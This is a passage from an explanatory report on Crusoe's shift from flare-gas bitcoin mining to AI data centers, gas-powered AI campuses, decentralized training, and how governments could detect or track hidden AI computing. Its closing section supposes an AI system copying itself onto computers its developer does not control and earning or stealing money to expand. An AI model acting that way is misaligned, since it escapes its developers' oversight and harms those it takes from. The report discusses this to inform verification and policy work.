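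Earlier publicity was just as vague. *Slice of Silicon Valley Grows in the Bakken*, an item in the petroleum engineers' magazine JPT about Crusoe's new building in Williston, North Dakota, links the company's growth there to demand from self-driving cars, chatbots and the metaverse. Lochmiller planned to raise the company's staff in the region from about 40 to nearly 100. He talked about what stranded gas could do for AI developers, but the item includes no figure for its existing use in AI.

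The sale is better evidence that Crusoe did little AI work at wells. NYDIG, the bitcoin company that bought the mining business, took over more than 270 megawatts of generating equipment, according to Data Center Dynamics. Crusoe had only ever deployed just over 250 megawatts of containers, so it can't have kept many generators for AI work at wells. It also would probably not have sold the whole flare-gas business to a bitcoin company if much of that business's income came from AI.

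Running AI at the wellhead was most likely a sideline for Crusoe. An average 0.6-megawatt container could power roughly 400 GPUs of the early 2020s, so a handful of containers would have been enough to make all of Crusoe's public statements about this work true.

### The cloud service, Abilene and the sale

Crusoe's AI business grew mostly in ordinary buildings. When it launched a cloud service, which rents out computing over the internet, it took space in colocation data centers, where several companies share one operator's building and power supply. One was in Iceland. Crusoe later started building permanent data centers of its own. It formed a $5 billion joint venture to build sites in the United States, mostly for the AI cloud company CoreWeave, and developed a campus at Abilene, Texas, alongside Oracle for OpenAI's Stargate project. *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina,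 2026) reported that OpenAI trained its Astra model at Abilene.

Crusoe announced the sale to NYDIG on March 25, 2025, without disclosing the price. About 135 employees were to move with the business. NYDIG planned to keep investing in flare-gas mining. It belongs to the same group as Stone Ridge Energy, a large American gas producer.

On the same day, Lochmiller and Cavness put Crusoe's pipeline of possible AI projects at more than 10 gigawatts, forty times the capacity of the containers the company was selling. Crusoe said that its flare-gas business had "proved out a model that now much of the AI industry is following", meaning putting computers next to the power source. Many AI companies were doing that by 2026, but hardly any were using flare gas.

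### Toward five gigawatts

By June 2026 Crusoe had contracts for 4.9 gigawatts of AI capacity, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian account of a Bloomberg story. That is about twenty times the capacity of its mining fleet, though contracted capacity is not necessarily in operation. In the same week Crusoe said it had stopped building a 1.8-gigawatt campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, at the customer's request.

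Google has since bought Crusoe's site in southeast Wyoming. Crusoe said it had already chosen the site, obtained approvals and worked out a power strategy. Presumably that preparation was much of what Google paid for. CleanSpark had similarly bought the site of a Chinese-owned bitcoin mine in Cheyenne without the machines.

Crusoe was also buying engines again. On June 3, 2026, Bergen Engines announced an agreement to supply it with about 750 megawatts of gas generators, nearly three times the capacity that had gone to NYDIG. The agreement consists of a contract for 438 megawatts and a less binding letter of intent for another 310, according to Power Online's *Bergen Engines Signs Approx. 750MW U.S. Power Agreement With Crusoe* (2026). The engines will run around the clock at large campuses, many of which also draw on the grid.

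Crusoe has also partnered with the reactor developer Aalo Atomics to run AI computing on nuclear power at Idaho National Laboratory, according to *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration* (Patel, 2026). In September 2026 Crusoe announced that it had raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion.

### The gas for one gigawatt

The bitcoin mine in the earlier example ran on 300 Mcf of gas a day, which made 1.25 megawatts in a generator that used 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt campus with equally efficient generators would need far more:

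- electricity = 1,000,000 kilowatts × 24 hours = 24 million kilowatt-hours a day
- energy in the gas = 24 million × 10,000 Btu = 240 billion Btu a day
- volume of gas = 240 billion ÷ 1 million Btu per Mcf = 240,000 Mcf a day
- number of flares = 240,000 ÷ 300 = 800

In about three months the campus would burn as much gas as Crusoe kept out of flares in almost seven years.

Oil producers flare enough gas worldwide for this, but it is spread over oil fields on several continents, and a campus needs it in one place. The 167 billion cubic meters flared in 2025 come to about 16 million Mcf a day, which could supply 67 gigawatts at the same efficiency. Supplying all of Crusoe's contracts from June 2026 would take about 7 percent of that gas.

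Bigger flares and more efficient power plants reduce the problem without solving it. A plant that turned 55 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity would need about 150 million cubic feet of gas a day to produce a gigawatt, which 30 flares of 5 million cubic feet a day each could supply. Plants that efficient are large and permanent, so somebody would have to lay pipes from all 30 flares to one site. Once the gas was gathered there, connecting it to the wider pipeline network and selling it to other buyers may well be worthwhile. The data center would then pay the market price, so its owner could just as well have built next to an existing pipeline.

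The gas flow from oil wells also declines. Crusoe could truck a container to another well when that happened, but a campus can't be moved. If the flow from the 800 small flares fell by 20 percent a year, the campus would have to connect 160 new ones every year to stay at full power.

An AI company has less reason than a miner to go to this trouble, because fuel takes a smaller share of its revenue. At $3 per Mcf, the gas for a kilowatt-hour costs 3 cents. The mine in the earlier example was earning 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in early December 2026, so paying for gas would have taken three-quarters of its revenue. Crusoe reports contracts worth more than $140 billion. If they cover 5 gigawatts for 15 years, they bring in about 21 cents per kilowatt-hour, and gas would take a seventh of that. The 15 years is a guess, but shorter contracts would make the share smaller.

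By the same numbers, this campus would lose about five times as much revenue per megawatt as the miner would from an hour without gas, so a dependable supply is worth paying for.

### A gas field in Alaska

The stranded gas on Alaska's North Slope is concentrated in large fields. No pipeline carries it to market, so oil companies have mostly pumped it back underground or burned it as fuel in the fields. STAK Energy, an Anchorage company, wants to burn it in a 1-to-3-gigawatt power plant beside a data center, about 26 miles south of the oil-field town of Deadhorse. The plant would not connect to any utility grid. Even 1 gigawatt is more than the peak demand of the grid that serves Anchorage and Fairbanks (Alaska News, *State offers lease for what would be Alaska's first giant data center*, 2026).

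At full capacity the plant would burn 350 to 500 million cubic feet of gas a day. The upper figure is as much as almost 1,700 flares would burn at 300 Mcf a day each. If that much gas supplies all 3 gigawatts, the plant will turn about half of its energy into electricity, compared with a third for the generator in the mining example.

STAK announced in November 2026 that ExxonMobil had agreed to sell it gas for 15 years. *How Alaska could become a data center hub* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the gas will come from fields already producing. At 500 million cubic feet a day, STAK would use 2.7 trillion cubic feet over the 15 years, less than a tenth of the North Slope's known reserves.

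Alaska's Department of Natural Resources approved a 50-year lease of about 715 acres of state land for a gas-powered data center on November 10, 2026. It had received more than 1,200 public comments, most of them opposed, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska approves 50-year land lease for large natural gas-powered data center* (2026). The nearest permanent community is about 60 miles away, but the site is visible from the only highway in the region. The department accepted that the noise could carry for miles and that the project would add to the harm oil development had done to caribou and subsistence hunting.

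STAK needs far more approvals than a miner needed to put a container on an existing oil pad. After the lease, it still needs a federal wetlands permit, state air and wastewater permits, permits from the North Slope Borough, and separate state approval for its gas pipeline. Alaska News' *STAK says ExxonMobil signed 15-year gas deal* (2026) reports that the company's development plan included one or more lines to fields 25 to 90 miles away.

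The lease may also give the state a measurement of the site's electricity use. STAK will owe either rent based on the land's value or a fee on the electricity delivered to the computers, whichever is larger, so somebody has to measure that electricity. Alberta's regulators had no such figure for Link Global's off-grid plants, and the U.S. government gave up trying to collect one from American miners.

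STAK is far from certain to build anything. It has not named a customer or explained how it will pay for the project, and state officials said the law didn't require it to disclose its financing. STAK estimated the cost at about $500 million in its application, but its founder, Sparrow Mahoney, told a conference in May that the first phase of the power system alone would need about $20 billion. The target for first power has slipped from late 2028 to 2030. The lease costs little to hold, since the advance rent is about $7,150 a year.

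A proposed $55 billion pipeline would carry North Slope gas south for use in Alaska and for export. STAK's chief development officer, Kay Zinngrabe, told Newsweek that the company wanted both the pipeline and its own project to succeed. There is plenty of gas for both, but the pipeline would give ExxonMobil other buyers, so STAK might have to pay more when its 15-year deal ends.

### Turbines in Memphis and Southaven

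Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, put its generators next to a large city, where residents could see and hear them. Its first big data center, Colossus 1, began operating in South Memphis, Tennessee, in June 2024, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). The law center, which represents xAI's opponents, says the company unlawfully installed 35 gas turbines there. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Musk's xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* that xAI applied for air permits about six months after it started running as many as 35 turbines.

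The turbines ran as temporary equipment under a 364-day rule, according to the Tri-State Defender, a Memphis newspaper. On July 2, 2025, the county health department granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines. The NAACP and a local group appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit in December by a vote of six to one.

By then xAI was doing much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data center called Colossus 2. This time the state regulator knew in advance. In July 2025 it told xAI that the turbines would need no permit because they were "mobile", since each sat on a trailer, and "temporary", since each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI installed 27 of them between August and December, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). They can generate at least 495 megawatts, nearly 50 times the limit for a plant under Alberta's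 old exemption. At the mining example's efficiency, they would burn as much gas as 400 small flares. The gas has to come by pipeline because Memphis is not in an oil-producing region.

Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously in March 2026 to let xAI install 41 permanent turbines (Stribling, 2026, *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*). State officials had been in a hurry, and one told the federal EPA in an email of December 22, 2025, that "upper management" wanted the draft permit out for public comment by January 15 (email published in Our Tupelo, 2026, *State board approves xAI permit*). The NAACP and two other groups have appealed the permit.

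The NAACP also sued xAI over the 27 temporary turbines in April 2026, under the federal Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue polluters. A federal rule cited in the complaint treats a turbine as stationary unless it moves, or is meant to move, while operating, even if it is mounted on a vehicle such as a trailer for portability.

In the NAACP's lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, the company argued that only the government can enforce federal law, and the US Justice Department took its side in June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). On October 19 the court refused to let the department end the case. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss it and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi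 gas turbines* (2026), Brown accepted that the state had told xAI its view but said that view did not bind the court.

The case now goes ahead, and the court hasn't yet set any penalty. The NAACP has also asked for an emergency order, alleging in Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* that xAI added more turbines without permits after the lawsuit began. In April the plaintiffs said the plant could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. By October their estimate had risen to more than 5,000 tons, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026).

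The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted the whole plant as one violation, a year of operation would cost xAI at most about $45 million in penalties, or about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at full output. That rate is close to what Avex paid in Alberta for its unlicensed plant, and would be a minor expense for a company building at this scale. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, enough to make waiting for a permit the less expensive choice.

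The neighbors in Southaven had to find a court willing to disagree with their state, whereas the problem in Alberta had been detection.

### What AI builders kept from mining

The clearest similarity between AI companies and oil-field miners is that both generate power on site. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had taken over orders for more than 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*). That is about $2 million per megawatt, two and a half times the price assumed for the mining generator. The deal may cover more than the generators, but AI companies probably also pay extra to avoid waiting for a grid connection or for a manufacturer to fill earlier orders.

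Most of the people who knew how to run engines in remote places did not follow Crusoe into AI data centers. The founders stayed, but 135 employees were due to go to NYDIG with the generators. Their experience could have helped AI developers. Latitude Media's October 2026 newsletter *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reported that developers were breaking gas turbines and calling power companies for help because they had no maintenance expertise of their own. It added that on-site gas plants were exposed to fuel price shocks and pipeline limits. Miners using flare gas faced little risk from either.

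Link Global, a bitcoin miner, and xAI had the same incentive to build before they had permits, since every month spent waiting was a month without income from expensive machines. AI builders need not have learned the practice from miners. xAI did not come out of the mining business, and Crusoe, which did, waited for an air permit for its six large engines in Montana.

Crusoe kept the container for its modular AI data centers, called Spark, which it builds in its own factories and trucks to places with spare power. According to the company, this cuts the work on site from years to weeks. Lochmiller said a plant outside Denver would eventually make up to a gigawatt of them a year, four times the capacity of all the containers Crusoe put in oil fields. The first units run in Reno, Nevada, on solar panels and old electric-car batteries. They are for inference, answering users' requests with a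 finished model, which needs far fewer chips in one place than training does. STAK's plan for Alaska also uses modular buildings, raised above the gravel so that Arctic air can cool them.

Other miners converted whole sites. Core Scientific, one of the largest American bitcoin miners, agreed in June 2024 to host about 200 megawatts of computing for CoreWeave, which had started out mining ethereum on GPUs. IREN, an Australian miner with a large site in Texas, signed a $9.7 billion AI computing contract with Microsoft in November 2025. A conversion means removing the mining machines and installing better cooling and backup power. The AI company mainly wants the old mine's land, its substation and above all its grid connection, which could take years to get anywhere else. A mine on an oil pad has no grid connection to offer, which is probably one reason Crusoe's containers went to a bitcoin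 company.

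## Whether AI computing could spread to small remote sites, and be found there

A generator on an oil pad could power AI servers as well as mining machines, but the servers would cost about 24 times as much per megawatt. An owner would therefore care much less than a miner about cheap energy and much more about keeping the servers busy.

### What a megawatt of computers costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, cites figures from the mining company IREN in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). In November 2024, IREN assumed a price of $18.90 per terahash per second for machines that used 15 joules per terahash. One megawatt can run 66,667 terahashes per second at that efficiency, so a megawatt of these machines would cost $1.26 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* puts a gigawatt of AI servers at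 $30 billion, or $30 million per megawatt, plus $14 billion per gigawatt for the building, land, cooling and electrical equipment.

| For one megawatt of machines | Bitcoin mining | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $1.26 million | $30 million |
| Site and other equipment | $0.75 million | $14 million |
| A year's electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.44 million | $0.44 million |
| Years of electricity that would cost as much as the computers | 3 | 68 |

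Cooling and other overheads can add about half to an AI site's power bill, but electricity would still be a minor cost.

Electricity matters even more for outdated mining machines. After mining revenue fell in November 2025, Bitmain quoted about $4 per terahash for some water-cooled models in its older S19 series, according to TodayOnChain. If those machines use 20 joules per terahash, a megawatt of them costs $200,000, which is less than six months of their electricity. Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* estimates that older machines earned about 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour that month, close to what miners were paying for power on average. A difference of one cent per kilowatt-hour can therefore decide whether a mine runs.

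An AI operator who writes off the servers over five years has to recover $6 million a year per megawatt, or 68 cents per kilowatt-hour. (The estimate of 21 cents for Crusoe's contracts was lower, presumably because many of its customers supply their own chips.) In the earlier mining example, free gas cut the cost of electricity from 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2.4, the cost of running the generator. That saves about $228,000 a year per megawatt, which is almost two-thirds of the mine's revenue at December 2026 levels. For the AI operator, the same saving is less than 4 percent of the yearly cost of the servers, and two weeks of idle servers a year would cancel it.

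Rental prices lead to the same conclusion. *Orion-100B*, by Steffen Cruz of Macrocosmos, a company that trains models over the internet, puts the rent for eight of Nvidia's B200 chips at about $50 an hour in mid-2026. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt, and Epoch AI's *AI datacenter power* multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking and cooling. The eight chips need about 20 kilowatts, which costs $1 an hour at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. An A100, a chip from 2020, rents for $1.25 an hour and uses about 5 cents of electricity in that time. Miners left old S9s at remote wells because an S9 was nearly worthless without cheap power. The A100 still rents for 25 times the cost of its power, so its owner has little reason to move it to an oil field.

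Expensive power wouldn't make much difference either. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt site would spend $1.3 billion a year on electricity, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, a summary of research by the brokerage Bernstein. That is about 4 percent of the price of the servers.

AI companies pay extra to get power sooner, and a flare pad can supply 1.25 megawatts within months. But a company getting 100 megawatts this way would need 80 pads, each with its own generator, internet link and repair visits. Most AI companies have preferred to take over the miners' grid connections. The 11 largest listed miners in the United States cut their hash rate by about 7 EH/s in the first quarter of 2026 as they leased power capacity to AI companies for 10 to 15 years, according to VanEck, an investment firm with a stake in bitcoin. VanEck expects governments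 that own stranded hydropower and gas to take over the mining.

### Training one model at many sites

Developers usually train a large AI model in one data center because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Each group of chips processes its own share of the data and works out how to change the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The groups then average their changes before continuing. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. Over an ordinary home connection, each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and Epoch AI calculates that the whole training would take 5,000 years.

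In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", that needs far fewer exchanges. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it for many steps without contacting the others. Then the sites exchange only the net result:

- a site's change = parameters at the last exchange − the site's parameters now
- average change = sum of all the sites' changes ÷ number of sites
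- new shared parameters = old shared parameters − step size × average change

In practice, the last line also includes some momentum from earlier rounds, which produced much better models than plain averaging. If the sites train for 500 steps between exchanges, they send 500 times less data, and DiLoCo reports only a small loss of quality.

Developers can shrink each exchange further by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds. They can also divide the parameters into fragments and send one at a time while the chips keep computing.

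The loss of quality grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that spreading a run across eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power. If that trend continued, a run spread across 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a run at one site to reach the same quality.

Several developers have since tried such methods on larger models. NVIDIA connected separate data centers, and Google tested a newer version of DiLoCo, which Douillard (2026) describes in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. Cruz reports runs over the open internet, as do Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) in *Covenant-72B*.

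| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 (NVIDIA) | 340 billion | Separate data centers | 21 milliseconds round trip | Over 96% of single-site efficiency |
| Decoupled DiLoCo (Google) | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods on the same links |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants at a time | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | 94.5% of time spent computing |
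| Orion-100B | 100 billion | Five US data centers | About 1,300 megabits per second down, 860 up | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

The efficiency figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In Google's other tests, models trained with the new method scored 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

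Covenant-72B is the most relevant example for remote sites, because its developers finished a large model with participants they did not choose. At least 70 took part during the run, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging results. The finished model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally on almost twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that people would have been pleased to use Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it was a bit old-fashioned for 2026.

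Covenant-72B's twenty participants had eight chips each, or 160 in total. At 2.5 kilowatts per chip, the whole run drew about 400 kilowatts, less than an average Crusoe container. A developer with the money could therefore have trained the model in a single container and avoided the exchanges between participants.

The 500-megabit-per-second connection speed and 70-second transfer time given for this run are hard to reconcile. A full set of changes to the model's 72 billion parameters takes up 288 gigabytes, which the developers compressed 146-fold, to about 2 gigabytes. Each participant had to download the changes from up to 19 others, or about 37 gigabytes. At 500 megabits per second in total, that would have taken ten minutes and left the chips idle for a third of the time. The speed limit may have applied to each of a participant's eight chips, for a total of about 4 gigabits per second.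 Few satellite links at oil wells could carry that.

Orion-100B's developers instead split the model itself between 16 chips, each of which held a few layers and passed its output to the next. Three such chains worked in parallel. This lets somebody with a single chip take part, but the chips have to send data at every step, so the developers compressed each transfer from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. They stopped after two days to save money, when the model had trained on only 1.1 billion tokens (word fragments). At the run's speed of about 9,000 tokens a second, training on a trillion would have taken three and a half years. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* claims a run with 107 billion parameters and "reasonable convergence", meaning that training still worked acceptably at that size.

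Google's newer method also tolerates interruptions, which matters at a site with an unreliable gas supply. A central program collects the changes from whichever sites are ready and continues without the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 13 seconds. The chips spent 40 percent of their time on useful work when they were all in one group, and 86 percent when they were divided into 16 independent groups. If a well ran dry, the other sites could keep training, but the owner of the idle servers would still lose about $16,000 a day per megawatt.

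At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing used to train leading models like xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, so they would catch up in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because it does not expect these projects to gather enough chips this decade.

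A gigawatt of AI computing would fill about 1,700 containers of Crusoe's average size, four times as many as the company ever deployed. If the quality loss grew as Epoch AI suggests, training across that many sites would take about four times as much computing as training at one, wasting about three-quarters of the chips' capacity.

Large companies have a better reason to link a few big sites. The record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and it is getting harder to find enough power in one place. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data*, reports that the largest groups of chips are starting to spread across regions. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt training run at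 a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. The dozen sites would average more than 800 megawatts each, over three times the capacity of Crusoe's whole mining fleet, so spreading them out would not hide them.

### Running a finished model in one container

Running a finished model suits a remote site much better, because each server can work alone. A 0.6-megawatt container can power about 240 B200s, or 30 servers of eight. Each server has roughly 1,400 gigabytes of memory, enough for a 671-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, so the container could run 30 copies.

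The container's internet connection can be modest. If each server produces 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, the container would produce 150,000, enough for 3,000 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. At about four bytes of text per token, that is only about 5 megabits per second. A good satellite link could carry ten times as much, which would allow for formatting and the users' questions. Users would notice the 600-millisecond delay on Crusoe's satellite links, but they could tolerate it if they already wait several seconds for an answer.

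The harder problem is leaving valuable equipment at an unstaffed well. By Epoch AI's estimates, the servers in that container would cost about $12 million, compared with about $760,000 for mining machines using the same power. The owner would want guards, insurance and a technician nearby, which would probably cost more than the free gas would save.

Small users don't need a container. NVIDIA (2026) describes running what it calls "frontier-class" models on eight linked DGX Sparks, which are desktop computers unrelated to Crusoe's Spark containers. Each draws at most 240 watts, so the eight together use less than 2 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle. An office could run them without a noticeable change in its electricity bill.

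Remote servers that only run models can still help to train them. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, a model writes many answers to each problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. The servers that write the answers can use a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they can be far from the servers that adjust it. Epoch AI describes a 2025 run, INTELLECT-2, that used more than 800 machines over the internet, with four times as much computing for writing answers as for adjusting the model. A rule that covered only training sites could miss most of the chips in a run like that.

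### What satellites, meters and records can show

Most research on finding AI sites concerns international treaties. If countries agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the others had data centers they hadn't declared. *How to Catch a GPU* is the most detailed comparison of detection methods by size of site. In it, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure sites by the number of Nvidia H100 chips they could hold, at about 1 kilowatt each:

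| Power | H100 chips | Cooling equipment visible from above | Data centers worldwide at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | Chillers like those of many other buildings | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 0.1 MW | 100 | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. In the test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are too few to show where the limit lies. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

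Most flare-gas sites would fall below Clymer's limit. A 10-megawatt plant with an ordinary generator burns 2,400 Mcf of gas a day, eight times as much as the small flare in the mining example. Even the large pad near Sidney, Montana, used enough gas for only about 5 megawatts.

In other ways, a small data center is easier to find on an oil pad than in a city, where it could be in any of thousands of buildings, because regulators already have a list of wells. If satellites show a flare shrinking and no new pipeline has opened, an official can ask the oil company where the gas went and check the answer against its production, sales and fuel records. A generator that burned 240 Mcf a day to supply 1 megawatt would use a large share of the gas on many pads.

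Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that infrared images could also reveal a working data center, because its temperature stays about the same day and night. A site with its own generator gives off about three times as much heat as the computers alone, since a typical engine turns only a third of the fuel's energy into electricity. Neither infrared nor ordinary images are likely to show whether the computers are running AI, so someone still has to visit the site to find out.

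Electricity records can help find AI data centers on the grid. Offices use much less power at night, but AI data centers run around the clock, as do bitcoin mines, cold stores and some factories. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the 137 American bitcoin mines on the EIA's list as sites that could be mistaken for AI data centers. A utility can check by asking the customer or sending an inspector. At 0.1 megawatts the search becomes impractical, because millions of businesses use that much power.

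Network traffic is the least studied detection method. Koopmanschap and Barten treat it only briefly and estimate no minimum size. Training over the internet should leave a recognizable pattern. A participant in the Covenant-72B run downloaded tens of gigabytes about every 21 minutes for weeks, which an internet provider could see even if it couldn't read the data. Text from a finished model uses so little bandwidth that traffic volume alone wouldn't reveal it.

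Other clues come from people and companies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) recommends checking news reports, social media posts and the records of companies that supply data centers with specialized equipment. It also proposes inspecting suspect sites and, as in nuclear inspections, checking that a declared building matches its design and has no hidden rooms. Whistleblowers are another source, but a small site has few employees who could report it. HaoBTC needed only seven people to look after more than 10,000 mining machines in Sichuan.

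People had proposed undersea data centers as a way around an AI treaty, but nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would be to detect. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) therefore examines whether heat, sound or images could reveal undeclared computers on the seabed.

### Keeping track of the chips instead

If small sites are hard to find, governments could track chips from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. Seven include a register of chip locations, six include tracking of chip production, and five would require owners to report how they use their computing power.

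Some of the proposed limits can't work without a register. One draft treaty would monitor any group of 16 or more H100s, but a group of 16 draws about 16 kilowatts and is far too small to find from above. The draft would also prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, while other proposals set the limit as high as 10^27. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 calculations, by the usual rule of six per parameter per token, so it would have been legal under all of these proposals but subject to monitoring under the strictest.

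AI chip production depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore register almost every new AI chip.

Like AI chips, mining machines came from few suppliers, yet governments did not track them. Even China, when it banned mining, did not require manufacturers to report where their machines went. A concentrated industry makes tracking possible, but a government still has to demand the records, update them when chips are resold, and send someone to check them.

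A register of new chips would also miss those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. They think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. Those million chips could draw a gigawatt, though most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips.

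Chips could report their own location, which would help track chips that are resold or stolen. Scher and Thiergart consider the technique fairly straightforward but warn that current chips probably aren't secure enough for inspectors to trust the locations they report. Until they are, a register would need spot checks.

### Who might want computing outside oversight

People worry about several possible users of unsupervised computing. A government might secretly train a model forbidden by a treaty it had signed, or a company might secretly train one to avoid a national law. An AI system might copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, then earn or steal money to get more of them. Human backers might also buy and install equipment for an AI system.

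A government could afford the chips and protect a remote site from inspectors, as Bhutan's secrecy about its Bitcoin mines suggests. But a state with a power grid and military bases has little need to put its chips at an oil well, and training a leading model would take many more chips than a well can power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner worked to hide it, although this would be difficult at the larger end of that range.

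An AI system acting alone would find an oil well even less useful, because somebody has to sign a gas contract, haul in a generator and repair it. Renting computers online would be much easier, so in this scenario the checks that cloud companies make on their customers matter more than satellite images of oil fields. But only two of the eight sets of proposals would require such checks.

Researchers who favor regulating AI through its hardware reply that the chips are scarce, expensive and traceable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that large data centers have been an attractive target for regulation because they are easy to detect and belong to a few organizations. This reply is strong for the largest models, because a secret gigawatt project would need about $30 billion of servers from a supply chain with few factories, and someone would have to account for them.

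The reply is weaker for smaller models. Training Covenant-72B needed 160 chips at a time, and more efficient methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability. A dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today might take 10,000 in a few years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips does. Epoch AI similarly concludes from training over the internet that rules that rely on large data centers can't control models that people can train without one.

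Epoch AI uses bitcoin to estimate how far such training could grow. It values the equipment on the bitcoin network at about $30 billion, which would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, enough to train a leading model at the end of 2025. The comparison helps in judging how much money strangers will put into a shared network, but mining chips can't train AI models. Owners of AI chips also need somebody to pay them for training, whereas miners receive new coins from the bitcoin network.

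Covenant-72B paid its participants through a system that resembles a mining pool. Anyone with enough hardware could join, and a program set rewards by scoring whether each participant's work improved the model. The owner of GPUs at a remote well could therefore earn money without having any customers, as a miner does. But eight B200s would rent for $50 an hour anywhere, and their electricity would cost $1 an hour, so cheap power at the well would save little by comparison.

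Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of AI sites with Bitcoin mines is sound for electricity records, since both draw steady power all day. It applies best to large mines on the grid, which make up most of EIA's list. Mining containers on oil pads would better show what small AI sites might look like, but few of them are on that list.
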